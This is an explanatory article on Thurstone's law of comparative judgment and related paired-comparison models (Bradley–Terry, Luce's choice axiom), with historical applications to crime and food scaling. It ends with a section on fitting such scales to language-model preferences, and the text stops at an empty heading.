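# Thurstone's law of comparative judgment and the scaling of preferences from paired comparisons

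## How does the law of comparative judgment turn choices into distances?

The law of comparative judgment is a mathematical model that turns answers of the form "A is more than B" into positions on a numerical scale. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced it in 1927. It came from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli such as weights and lights relate to sensations. Because the model requires no physical measurement, psychologists could also apply it to attitudes, tastes and moral judgments. Statisticians and economists developed closely related models, and engineers now use one of these to train language models on human preferences.

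Unlike the weight of a metal cylinder, the excellence of a page of handwriting or the seriousness of a crime can't be measured with an instrument. Yet most people can look at two pages and say which is better. A paired comparison is a judgment of which of two items has more of some attribute or is preferred. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone required only an attribute about which a judge can think "more" or "less". The experimenter has to choose that attribute in advance because, as Thurstone pointed out in *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), people would rank the same handwriting specimens differently for general excellence than for legibility or size of letters.

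Consistent comparisons yield a ranking. Thurstone also wanted distances, measured on what *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) calls an interval scale. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but ratios of differences have meaning. Temperature is the usual example. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, because the ratio changes when we convert to Fahrenheit. But a rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20 on either scale.

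### From wavering impressions to a formula

Thurstone came to the problem while teaching psychophysics at the University of Chicago, where students were supposed to learn the subject by judging which of two weights felt heavier. In *The Measurement of Value* (1959), he recalled asking them instead which of two offenses seemed more serious, and tabulating the share who chose each. He wondered whether a theory could fit the whole table so well that it could be used to recover a few of the proportions if someone erased them. Finding the answer took him many months, "longer than I should admit".

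The law starts from the fact that people judge inconsistently. A judge who compares the same two pages of handwriting many times will sometimes change the verdict. Thurstone inferred that the impression each page makes varies, so that it looks a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others. The average position of these impressions is the item's scale value, S. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, is its dispersion, σ (Thurstone's term was "discriminal dispersion"). The dispersion is small for a plain specimen but may be large for a beautiful page in an unfamiliar script, because the judge is unsure how to rate it.

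A comparison involves two such impressions at once. The judge reports item 1 as better whenever its momentary impression lies above that of item 2, that is, whenever the difference between the two is positive. If both impressions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and vary jointly in the usual way, their difference follows one too. The mean of that difference is S₁ − S₂, and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂). The share of occasions on which item 1 wins is the area of this curve to the right of zero:

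p₁₂ = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

Here Φ(z) stands for the part of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An experimenter knows p₁₂ and wants the scale values, so Thurstone wrote the relation the other way round:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The quantity x₁₂ is the normal deviate of the observed proportion of times the judge picks item 1, and it can be looked up in a table. It is 0 at 50 percent, 0.67 at 75 percent, 1.28 at 90 percent and 2.33 at 99 percent, and it is negative below 50 percent.

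The remaining symbol, r, is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. Thurstone thought mood and contrast both affect it. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both pages, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because a very fine page can make its neighbor look worse.

The formula gives a finite distance only when some answers differ. If every answer favors item 1, the normal deviate x is infinite, and the comparison shows only that the two items are far apart. Distances between remote items have to be added up from comparisons of closer items that judges sometimes confuse. Proportions near the extremes are also less reliable, because a small change in the answers changes x a lot. A drop from 99 to 98 percent lowers x by about 0.27, while a drop from 55 to 54 percent lowers it by only about 0.03. Thurstone therefore gave extreme proportions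 less weight in the calculation.

### The five cases

In its full form, the law has too many unknowns to solve for. Each of n items has a scale value and a dispersion, and each pair has its own correlation. The experimenter can set one item's scale value to zero and use its dispersion as the unit, which removes two unknowns. But n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there are as many correlations as observed proportions, and adding items does not leave any proportions to estimate the other scale values and dispersions. Thurstone therefore assumed that all pairs have the same correlation. Five items then give ten proportions for nine unknowns. The five "cases" of the law differ in how much more is assumed.

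| Case | Assumptions | Equation | Unknowns for n items |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One judge answers many times; r is the same for all pairs | The full law | 2n − 1 |
| II | Many judges answer once per pair; otherwise as Case I | The full law | 2n − 1 |
| III | r = 0 | S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) | 2n − 2 |
| IV | r = 0; dispersions differ moderately | S₁ − S₂ ≈ 0.707 x₁₂ (σ₁ + σ₂) | 2n − 2 |
| V | r = 0; all dispersions are equal | S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂ σ | n − 1 |

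Case IV replaces the square root with a sum, which saved labor for people who solved these equations by hand. The error is small, about 2 percent when one dispersion is 1.5 times the other. Case V assumes that the dispersions are equal, a far stronger claim about the items. Thurstone offered it for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against adopting it without an experimental test. Its assumption of zero correlation is harmless, since any correlation that is the same for every pair would only change the unit.

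Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, used three handwriting specimens to show that differences noticed equally often need not be equal. Specimen A has a dispersion of 1, B of 1.5 and C of 2.25. B lies 1 unit above A, and C lies 1.5 units above B. Under the law, judges prefer B to A in 71 percent of comparisons, and C to B equally often. The second distance is 50 percent larger than the first, but the larger dispersions make B and C harder to tell apart, so the percentages are the same. Anyone who applied Case V, which assumes equal dispersions, would wrongly conclude that the distances were equal.

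### A worked example, and how it can fail

Thurstone gave an example in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), an article on how students judged the seriousness of crimes. If 90 percent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, and 55 percent call B worse than C, then A and B must lie much farther apart than B and C.

In Case V, each distance is the normal deviate of the choice percentage multiplied by 1.414. The normal deviates of 90 and 55 percent are 1.28 and 0.13, so the distances are 1.81 and 0.18 in units of the common dispersion. The first distance is about ten times the second. If C is at zero, B is at 0.18 and A is at 1.99.

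The model also predicts the result for A against C, a pair the judges have not yet compared. Deviates add up along the scale, so the deviate for this pair should be 1.28 + 0.13 = 1.41, which corresponds to 92 percent. This is one of Thurstone's erased proportions, and the judges' choices can show whether the prediction is wrong.

Suppose only 76 percent call A worse than C. Case V cannot fit this result, because it places C below B and therefore predicts that A beats C more often than A beats B. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) state the general rule, called strong stochastic transitivity, in *Basic Measurement Theory*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Case III can still fit the data. If A and B have a dispersion of 1 and C has a dispersion of 3, it can produce all three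 percentages, 90 for A over B, 55 for B over C, and 76 for A over C. But the distances from A to B and from B to C are now 1.81 and 0.40, and their ratio has dropped from ten to less than five. No version of the law could fit a majority that called C worse than A, because A would have to lie above B, B above C, and C above A.

With three items, Case V uses two free scale values to fit three proportions, which leaves one test of the model. With 19 items, there are 171 proportions and 18 free values, which leaves 153 tests.

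The calculated proportions can closely match the observed ones even when the data mean nothing. The documentation of a statistics package on the Personality Project website gives an example in which Thurstone's method fits random rankings almost perfectly. Random rankings put every proportion near one half, and a scale with all items at nearly the same point reproduces those proportions very well. A close fit therefore supports the model only when the items differ enough for its predictions to be wrong.

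Unequal dispersions make the model more flexible, but they also leave the scale values less tightly determined. Suppes and Zinnes show that Case V yields an interval scale, while Case III can yield something weaker. In their example, three items with scale values of 1, 2 and 5 produce exactly the same proportions as items with values of 1, 2 and 6, if the dispersions are suitably changed. The middle item lies a quarter of the way from the lowest to the highest in the first solution and a fifth of the way in the second, so even ratios of differences are no longer meaningful. Thurstone calculated that Case III needs at least four items, but Suppes and Zinnes knew of no general result on how tightly larger sets would determine the scale.

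Using differences between scale values is a convention. If we replace each scale value in Case V with its exponential, the same proportions depend on ratios instead. The choices fit both forms equally well.

### Replacing one judge with many

In Case I, one person judges each pair many times, each time as if for the first time. This is feasible with lifted weights but hardly so with crimes. In Case II, many people therefore judge each pair once, and the analyst treats their answers as if they were one judge's repeated answers. Almost every practical use of the law relies on this step, called pooling.

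Dispersion measures wavering when the choices come from one judge, but when they are pooled across a group it also measures lasting disagreement between people. The formula does not separate the two. If 90 percent of judges choose A over B, the calculated distance is the same whether everyone leans toward A but wavers, or nine in ten are certain of A and the tenth is certain of B.

Thurstone thought it safe to assume a normal distribution of opinions about handwriting, provided the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. In the crime article he called the use of many judges "a weak point in the argument", but defended it by pointing to the fit of the results.

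Suppose 60 percent of a group like oysters more than any other food and 40 percent like them least, while 90 percent of each camp prefer corn bread to potatoes. Then 60 percent of the whole group prefer oysters to corn bread, and 60 percent prefer oysters to potatoes. From the first result and the preference for corn bread over potatoes, Case V predicts that 94 percent will prefer oysters to potatoes. No choice of unequal dispersions in Case III can lower that prediction to 60 percent. Comparing the predicted and observed percentages reveals the problem here, but could miss a milder split in tastes.

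Thurstone later gave similar examples in *The Measurement of Value*, where he wrote that for some items, such as artichokes, oysters and corn bread, the assumption of a normal distribution across people "is almost certainly not valid". He proposed building the scale from the consistency of individuals and assuming normal errors only within each person. Researchers can then check whether the group's opinions have one peak or two, instead of assuming one.

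### The dispute over the normal curve

Psychologists worried most about the law's assumption of normality, since it uses the normal curve to convert percentages into distances. In a 1951 handbook chapter, Stevens called this "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". He objected that researchers get an interval scale merely by assuming the shape of the distribution, and that the scale can be no better than that assumption.

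The choice of curve affects the distances. If perceived differences had a flat distribution instead of a bell-shaped one, the distances for 90 and 55 percent would be proportional to 40 and 5, the amounts by which each percentage exceeds 50. Their ratio would be eight, compared with ten under Case V.

Thurstone replied that the normal curve is part of the definition of the scale. We have no independent way to check the shape of the distribution, so we space the scale to make the impressions of an item form a normal curve. This is always possible for a single item, because any distribution becomes normal if one stretches the axis in the right places. With several items the assumption can fail, because the same spacing has to work for all of them. This is why Thurstone wrote in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* (1927) that the normal distribution "is not blindly assumed. It is tested for."

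*Psychophysical Analysis* describes a test for consistent spacing. The distance between A and B should stay the same whether it is calculated from how each compares with a third item, K, or with L or M instead. Thurstone reported that a simpler rule, which spaced impressions in inverse proportion to their frequency, failed this test. The normal curve passed in most experiments but failed for certain stimuli. A quick graphical version for Case V plots each item's normal deviate from its comparison with A on one axis and from its comparison with B on the other. The points should fall on a straight line with a slope of one.

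Such tests can distinguish the normal curve from a flat one. If the two adjacent pairs give 90 and 55 percent, the flat curve predicts 95 percent for A against C, while the normal curve predicts 92. But the logistic curve, a common alternative with a very similar shape, also predicts 92. The evidence for the normal curve was also weaker than the reply suggests. In his 1927 paper on the law, Thurstone recommended a systematic comparison with triangular and other distributions. He wrote that a proof in favor of the normal curve would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement, and acknowledged that the proof was lacking.

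Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, wrote Thurstone's assumptions as axioms and worked out which data could satisfy them. They began with a related method in which judges sort items into ordered categories, from worst to best. For each item, one converts the share of answers at or below each category boundary into a normal deviate. The axioms hold if and only if the deviates for any one item are a straight-line function of those for any other. This condition involves only observable data, so data from this method can refute the normality assumption.

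For paired comparisons, Adams and Messick found no simple condition like the straight line. Their axioms state that each item has a normal distribution, and that the proportion preferring one item to another is the area above zero in the distribution of differences. Data fit Case III if some set of scale values and dispersions solves all the resulting equations, which a mechanical procedure can determine in a finite number of steps. Adams and Messick also proved that some conceivable data violate the model, which answers the charge that it can't be tested. They cite work on the sorting method by Rozeboom and Jones, who found that scale values barely change when the data depart from normality. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to use the scale, but it also means that a sensible-looking scale is poor evidence that the normal curve is right.

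Case V distances can be valid even without the normal curve. Adams and Messick compared Thurstone's model with one that assumes only that a larger difference in scale value always goes with a larger proportion. Under that assumption, if A beats B exactly as often as B beats C, the two distances are equal, whatever the shape of the curve. If Case V fits and the items are spaced evenly enough, both models give the same scale, apart from the arbitrary zero and unit. The scale then depends much less on the normal curve than Stevens supposed. But this argument holds only if equal proportions mean equal distances, and in Thurstone's own handwriting specimens, two results of 71 percent correspond to different distances. Assuming equal dispersions is therefore more dangerous for an interval scale than assuming normality.

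## How is the law related to the Bradley–Terry model and Luce's choice axiom?

The law of comparative judgment explains choices through unobservable impressions, while the Bradley–Terry model and Luce's choice axiom describe the choices directly. For pairs, they still give nearly the same scale as Case V, the version of the law with equal dispersions. The differences are larger when people choose among three or more items.

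### Models that start from the choices

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives each item a positive number π, its worth, and sets the probability that people prefer item i to item j at

p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

An item with three times the worth of another wins 75 percent of their comparisons. The odds in its favor are π_i/π_j, or three to one. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference:

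log(p_ij / p_ji) = λ_i − λ_j, where λ = log π

The λs, which are the logarithms of the worths, are the model's scale values. The note *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to use these logarithms for any statement about differences between items. Multiplying every worth by the same constant shifts every λ by the same amount and leaves the predictions unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is in Thurstone's law.

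Before Bradley and Terry, Zermelo (1929) applied the formula to chess tournaments in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*.

Bradley (1982) illustrates the Bradley–Terry model in *Paired Comparisons* with a taste test of four versions of a product. The estimated worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. The second version has 4.8 times the worth of the first, so it should win 83 percent of their comparisons. It won 112 of 140, or 80 percent. Nobody had compared the third version with the fourth, but the model predicts that 62 percent would prefer the third. A standard test gave no reason to doubt the fit. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fits, and when it doesn't, one product often has a feature that the others lack.

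The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the choice axiom in 1959 for choices from sets of any size. Let p_T(i) be the probability that a person chooses item i from the full set T. For any smaller set S that contains i, the axiom requires

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / Σ p_T(k), summed over all items k in S

Suppose a person choosing among coffee, tea and milk picks coffee 50 percent of the time, tea 30 percent and milk 20 percent. If the milk runs out, Luce's choice axiom predicts that they will pick coffee 62.5 percent of the time (50/80), so the odds of coffee against tea remain five to three. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove that the axiom is equivalent to requiring that the odds between two options not depend on what else is on offer. They also quote Luce's later view that the axiom's greatest strength may be "as a canon of probabilistic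 rationality".

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) derives the Bradley–Terry model from Luce's choice axiom. If each item's worth π_i is the probability of choosing it from the full set, the axiom gives p_S(i) = π_i / Σ π_k for every smaller set S. When S contains only i and j, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Data on pairs cannot test the axiom itself, because it relates choices from larger sets to choices from smaller ones. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) make this point in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*. Pairwise data can test whether odds multiply, meaning that the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. In Thurstone's crime example, the 90 and 55 percent correspond to odds of 9 and 1.22. Their product is 11, which gives 92 percent for A over C, the same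 figure as Case V.

### Adding noise to a scale value

Case V and Luce's axiom are both random utility models, in which each item has a partly random value and the person chooses the item with the highest value. Here the value is the scale value plus noise, u_i + X_i, and the noise is independent across items and has the same distribution for each. Normal noise gives Case V, and double exponential noise, also called Gumbel noise, gives Luce's axiom. The probability that Gumbel noise X lies below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Its distribution has a single peak like the normal curve, but its right tail is longer than its left.

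Yellott (1977) gives the proof, which he credits to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. Suppose each item has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, at a constant rate equal to the item's worth π_i, and the person chooses the item whose clock rings first. The clock of an item with half the total worth then rings first half the time, as Luce's formula requires. Each clock's waiting time is exponentially distributed, and its negative logarithm equals log π_i plus Gumbel noise X_i. Since the shortest wait has the highest negative logarithm, choosing the first clock to ring is the same as choosing the highest u_i + X_i, with u_i = log π_i.

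Each kind of noise also has a proposed psychological explanation. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 proposal by Thompson and Singh, who treated a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. The sensation's distribution approaches the normal curve if the sensation is the average of these stimuli, and is typically Gumbel if it is the strongest of them.

### Why pairs do not reveal the noise

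In a paired comparison, only the difference between the two noise terms affects the choice. The difference between two Gumbel terms follows the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Adams and Messick proved in 1957 that a model of this kind agrees with Luce's axiom on pairs only if the differences are logistic.

But several kinds of noise produce logistic differences. The simplest alternative is Gumbel noise flipped left to right, with its long tail toward low values. Flipping both terms leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged, so no amount of data on pairs can distinguish the two versions. Yellott describes further examples, but they are too complicated to be an appealing basis for a theory of choice.

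Choices among three items can distinguish these models. Suppose people prefer A to B two-thirds of the time and A to C two-thirds of the time, and choose B and C equally often when comparing those two. When all three are offered, Luce's axiom predicts that they choose A 50 percent of the time. Flipped Gumbel noise gives 53 percent, and Case V gives 52 percent. Yellott proved that if a model with independent noise matches Luce's axiom on all pairs and triples, the noise must be double exponential. The differences in this example are small, so an experimenter would need many choices to detect them.

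The normal curve is an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent noise terms is normal, each term must be normal too. Paired comparisons that fit Case V perfectly would therefore show that the noise is normal. Thurstone seems to have taken this for granted nine years before Cramér's proof. The result depends on independence, because a mood that raises all impressions equally never changes a choice, so its distribution could have any shape.

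The lopsided shape of Gumbel noise also explains a puzzling result that Luce found. If the worst item is the one with the lowest momentary value, a person who follows the axiom when picking the best item cannot also follow it when picking the worst, unless all the items are equally attractive. Picking the lowest value amounts to reversing the sign of the noise, and Gumbel noise with its sign reversed violates the axiom.

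Yellott also looked for a simple principle that would have led Thurstone to Gumbel noise. He imagined a person choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then from a table with k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Among models with independent noise, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy this condition for every k and every set of scale values.

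With k servings of each drink, a person compares the best of k impressions of coffee with the best of k impressions of tea and of milk. For Gumbel noise, the largest of k values has the same distribution as a single value, shifted upward by log k. All three drinks get the same shift, so their chances of being chosen stay the same. For normal noise, the largest value also becomes less variable as k grows, so the favorite drink would be chosen more and more often as servings of every drink were added.

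### How far apart are the two curves?

For pairs, the choice between Case V and Bradley–Terry is a choice between the normal and the logistic curve. Each converts a preference rate into a distance:

| Preference rate | Distance in normal units (Case V) | Distance in log odds (Bradley–Terry) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |

Case V and Bradley–Terry use different units, so only the ratios of distances can be compared between them. The distance for a 90 percent preference is 1.9 times the distance for a 75 percent preference in Case V and 2 times in Bradley–Terry. For a 99 percent preference, the ratio is about 3.5 in Case V and more than 4 in Bradley–Terry. If an interval scale is based on nearly unanimous answers, the ratios of its distances therefore depend on which model the analyst chose.

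The predictions of Case V and Bradley–Terry differ much less. If A beats B and B beats C in 90 percent of comparisons each, Case V predicts that A beats C in 99.5 percent. Bradley–Terry multiplies the two odds of 9 to 1 to get 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent. Because C would rarely win under either model, telling them apart would take several hundred judgments of that pair.

Bradley reports that the two models also give very similar results in applications, and Hamilton and colleagues say the same of fitted models in general. Yellott mentions a third model, which the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969. It predicts 98 percent in the same example, and it fitted Dawkins's many paired comparisons about as well as Case V and Luce's axiom did. A good fit to pairs is therefore weak evidence for any particular curve. Researchers often choose a model for convenience. Bradley preferred the Bradley–Terry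 model because statisticians had extended it further, and it now also supplies the training objective for many reward models.

### When a third option enters

Unequal dispersions can matter far more than the shape of the curve. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone considered an election between two candidates who are equally popular on average. The first has a wide dispersion because some voters love this candidate and others hate them, while the second has a narrow dispersion because most voters are lukewarm. The two split the vote evenly. If a third candidate enters with the same average popularity and dispersion as the second, any two of the three would still tie head-to-head, but in the three-way race the first gets half the vote and the other two get a quarter each.

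Voters with an above-average opinion of the divisive candidate rank that candidate first, and the rest split between the two bland rivals. Thurstone's figures assume uncorrelated attitudes and are exact only in the limit of a very wide dispersion. With normal distributions and a dispersion three times that of the rivals, the divisive candidate gets 43 percent. Luce's axiom gives each candidate a third, because three items that tie in pairs must have equal worth. Case V also gives each a third, although it assumes normal distributions, so Thurstone's result comes from the unequal dispersions rather than the normal curve. Paired comparisons alone could not have revealed the divisive candidate's advantage, since every pair splits 50–50.

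The economist Gerard Debreu raised a related objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Suppose a listener is equally likely to choose a Debussy quartet or a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony. A second recording of the symphony, by another conductor, is then added, and the listener has no preference between the two recordings. Luce's axiom now implies that the probability of choosing Debussy falls from one-half to one-third. It seems more plausible that the listener would still choose Debussy half the time and split the other half between the recordings. Yellott's example avoids this problem only because he duplicated every drink equally.

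Thurstone's full law can handle Debreu's case through correlated perceptions. On a day when the listener is in the mood for Beethoven, both recordings seem more attractive, so their impressions rise and fall together. If the three items have equal scale values and equal dispersions, and only the impressions of the two recordings are correlated, the quartet's share is one-third at a correlation of zero, 45 percent at 0.9, and approaches one-half as the correlation approaches one. The correlation has to differ between pairs to have this effect. Yellott proved that a correlation common to all pairs makes no difference in Case V, even for larger sets of items.

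Luce recognized a limit of this kind. Hamilton and colleagues report that he expected people facing complex decisions to first sort the options into categories, and their final choice to depend on how they sorted them. Economists later built such categories into the nested logit model, which groups similar options and allows the noise within each group to be correlated.

### What a single scale value rules out

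Similarity also affects comparisons of pairs. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, retells an example by the statistician L. J. Savage in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony.

Neither Case V nor Bradley–Terry can reproduce this. Both imply strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The bicycle with the bell beats the plain one nearly every time, and the plain one ties with the pony, so both models predict that the bicycle with the bell will beat the pony nearly every time.

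He and Natenzon show that Thurstone's law with unequal dispersions and correlations requires less. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C more often than the smaller of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. This is because the law divides the difference in scale values by the standard deviation of the difference in impressions, which measures how hard the two items are to compare. That standard deviation behaves like a distance, so A and C can be harder to compare than the other two pairs, but their standard deviation can't exceed the sum of the other two.

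Several experiments have produced data that break the strong rule but satisfy the weaker one. Tversky and Russo (1969) asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates picked the slightly larger rectangle 85 percent of the time when the two had similar shapes, but only 67 percent of the time when the smaller one was replaced by a differently shaped rectangle of the same area. In a 2015 study by Lea and Ryan, female túngara frogs chose mating call B over A in 63 percent of trials, A over C in 84 percent, and B over C in only 69 percent.

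Neither Thurstone's law nor the Bradley–Terry model can fit a majority cycle, in which most answers favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. In both models, the item with the higher scale value wins more than half the comparisons, and this holds in Thurstone's law for any dispersions and correlations.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of the members rank the items A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is still a random utility model in the broad sense, since each choice follows one of three rankings drawn at random. But fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers gives all three items the same scale value, because each wins as often as it loses. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although the group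 actually splits two to one.

In 1969 Amos Tversky reported that individuals can also produce cycles. He used a series of gambles in which each step slightly raised the chance of winning and slightly lowered the prize. Some participants usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when they compared neighboring gambles, but the one with the better chance of winning when they compared the two ends of the series. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this pattern in an earlier session, so his results show that such cycles occur but not how common they are.

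In a 1992 review cited by He and Natenzon, Barbara Mellers and colleagues concluded that choices frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy the weaker forms, with "a few exceptions". Real choices are thus more likely to conflict with Case V's assumption of equal dispersions than with the idea that each item has a single scale value.

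## What have paired comparisons shown about the values of people and of AI systems?

Thurstone's 1927 study of crimes applied the law of comparative judgment to a moral question. Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of 19 offenses, from vagrancy to homicide. The students underlined the more serious offense in each pair. If the two seemed equally serious, they had to guess. Everyone received definitions of the offenses because some students in earlier trials had not known all the terms.

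### The scale of crimes

To place the offenses on a scale, Thurstone first assumed that they all had the same dispersion, as in Case V. He converted every percentage into its normal deviate and averaged each offense's deviates across the whole list. The distance between two offenses is the difference between their averages, so it depends on how they compare with all the other offenses as well as with each other. Vagrancy was the least serious, and Thurstone set it at zero.

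Thurstone admitted that assuming equal dispersions was "not theoretically satisfactory", but the calculation was unmanageable otherwise. Once he had the scale values, he dropped the assumption and estimated a dispersion for each offense. For any pair, the squared distance divided by the squared deviate gives the sum of the two squared dispersions. To find an offense's dispersion, he added these sums over all pairs that included it and compared the result with the total for the whole table.

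He could then check the model against the answers. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438, and forgery had a scale value of 1.562 and a dispersion of 0.613. The distance between them, 0.711, divided by √(0.438² + 0.613²), gives a deviate of 0.94. The model therefore predicts that 83 percent of students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 percent did. Other predictions missed by 6 or 7 points, and a few by 8 or 9. With 266 answers per pair, chance alone produces a standard error of about 3 points near an even split, so we should expect some misses of this size among 171 pairs. But Thurstone had calculated the scale values and dispersions from these same answers, so the predictions were not true forecasts.

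The scale placed all four sex offenses above every property offense. It ranked rape as the most serious crime and homicide second, but when the students compared the two directly, 56 percent called homicide worse. Thurstone thought the data might be unreliable. That is possible, because 56 percent of 266 people is only about two standard errors from an even split.

The assumption of equal dispersions could also be responsible. Suppose homicide really lies at 3.25 with a dispersion of 1.5, and rape lies at 3 with a dispersion of 1. Then 56 percent of students would call homicide worse than rape. But compared with a minor crime at zero with a dispersion of 1, 98 percent would call rape worse and only 96 percent would call homicide worse. Under Case V, the lower percentage would translate into a shorter distance from the minor crime, so rape would rank above homicide.

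About 70 years after the original study, Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same 171 pairs to 260 college students, who ranked homicide first. Homicide also ranks first in a set of 1966 data that Stone printed for comparison, which probably comes from Clyde Coombs's 1967 replication. Stone called the similarity to Thurstone's results remarkable, but the correlation between the two sets of scale values was 0.51, so the 1927 values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the later ones. Bootlegging changed the most from 1927, when Prohibition was still in force.

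*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) reported a replication that tested a weak point Thurstone had acknowledged, the pooling of many judges. Eighty students compared 10 crimes. Their pooled answers fit Thurstone's model very well, and the resulting scale resembled both Thurstone's and Coombs's. But when Borg analyzed the students individually, he found that 69 percent of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups, whose members divided the crimes into sets and did not compare seriousness across sets. The good fit, which was Thurstone's defense of pooling, did not reveal these subgroups. Borg concluded that the scales describe a regularity of the population.

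### Predicting menus and finding a zero

A scale is more useful if it can predict choices that were not used to build it. In *The Measurement of Value*, a 1952 lecture, Thurstone described such a test with food. Several hundred men took less than five minutes to rate 40 foods, marking for each one of nine phrases that expressed degrees of like and dislike. They also marked what they would choose from each of 16 menus.

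Thurstone used the ratings to predict 56 choice shares, such as the percentage of men who would pick vanilla ice cream from a particular list of desserts. All but one of the predictions came within 4 points. The prediction for the choice between roast beef and fried chicken was off by 8 points. Both dishes had ratings in the top two categories, which were probably too coarse to separate them. Although the data were ratings rather than paired comparisons, Thurstone analyzed them using the same concepts of scale value and dispersion. The result supports using such a scale to predict a group's choices, although the men only marked dishes on a form.

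Thurstone also wanted to find a zero for utility, the economist's term for how much someone values something. An interval scale shows how much better one gift is than another, but not whether either is worth having. So he asked several hundred people which birthday presents they preferred, including whether they would rather have gifts A and B together or gift C alone. Suppose A, B and C have scale values of 3, 4 and 5, and people are indifferent between the pair and C. If the values of gifts add up, the true zero is at 2 on this scale, and the gifts are worth 1, 2 and 3. The method fails if the gifts overlap in use, as two umbrellas would. Thurstone expected such effects to be negligible for a handful of different objects, but the experiment was still in progress when he gave the lecture.

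### Do the choices of language models fit a scale?

Language models can answer the same kinds of questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They fitted Case III of Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome its own dispersion and assumes no correlations. Because a language model does not remember its earlier answers, the researchers could ask it each question repeatedly, usually ten times, and did not need to pool answers from different respondents.

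Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about. The researchers' program started with a random batch of pairs, then repeatedly refitted the scale and picked new pairs of outcomes that had close scale values and had appeared in few comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in large language models. This conclusion combines the claims that the models' choices fit a scale, that the scale works as a utility function for gambles, and that what it measures motivates the models' behavior. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

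The evidence that the choices fit a scale is strong. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random answers. The fitted scale also predicted new choices better for larger models. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs among 144 teaching scenarios. The choices were 99.78 percent transitive, or almost free of cycles, and the scale matched the model's majority choice in 92.79 percent of pairs.

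These accuracy figures are better evidence for the order of the outcomes than for the distances between them. They measure how often the scale correctly predicts which of two outcomes a model chooses more than half the time. Stretching or squeezing the scale without reordering the outcomes would not change any of these predictions.

A scale also describes a model only in a particular role. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports separate Thurstone fits for a model's default assistant and six personas, using 6,000 tasks. No two sets of scale values had a correlation stronger than 0.51. Some disagreement was expected because the personas included an evil character and a slacker, but the results show that one network can produce several quite different scales. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several orderings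 predict a model's choices better than one.

Further training can weaken a scale as well. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's fitted choice probabilities lie, on average, from an even split, with 100 meaning complete certainty. The open-weight model Qwen3-14B's score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 after the researchers trained it on synthetic documents to give it new beliefs and habits. They treated this drop as damage, whereas a change in which outcomes the model prefers could be a legitimate effect of training.

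### Is the scale a utility for gambles?

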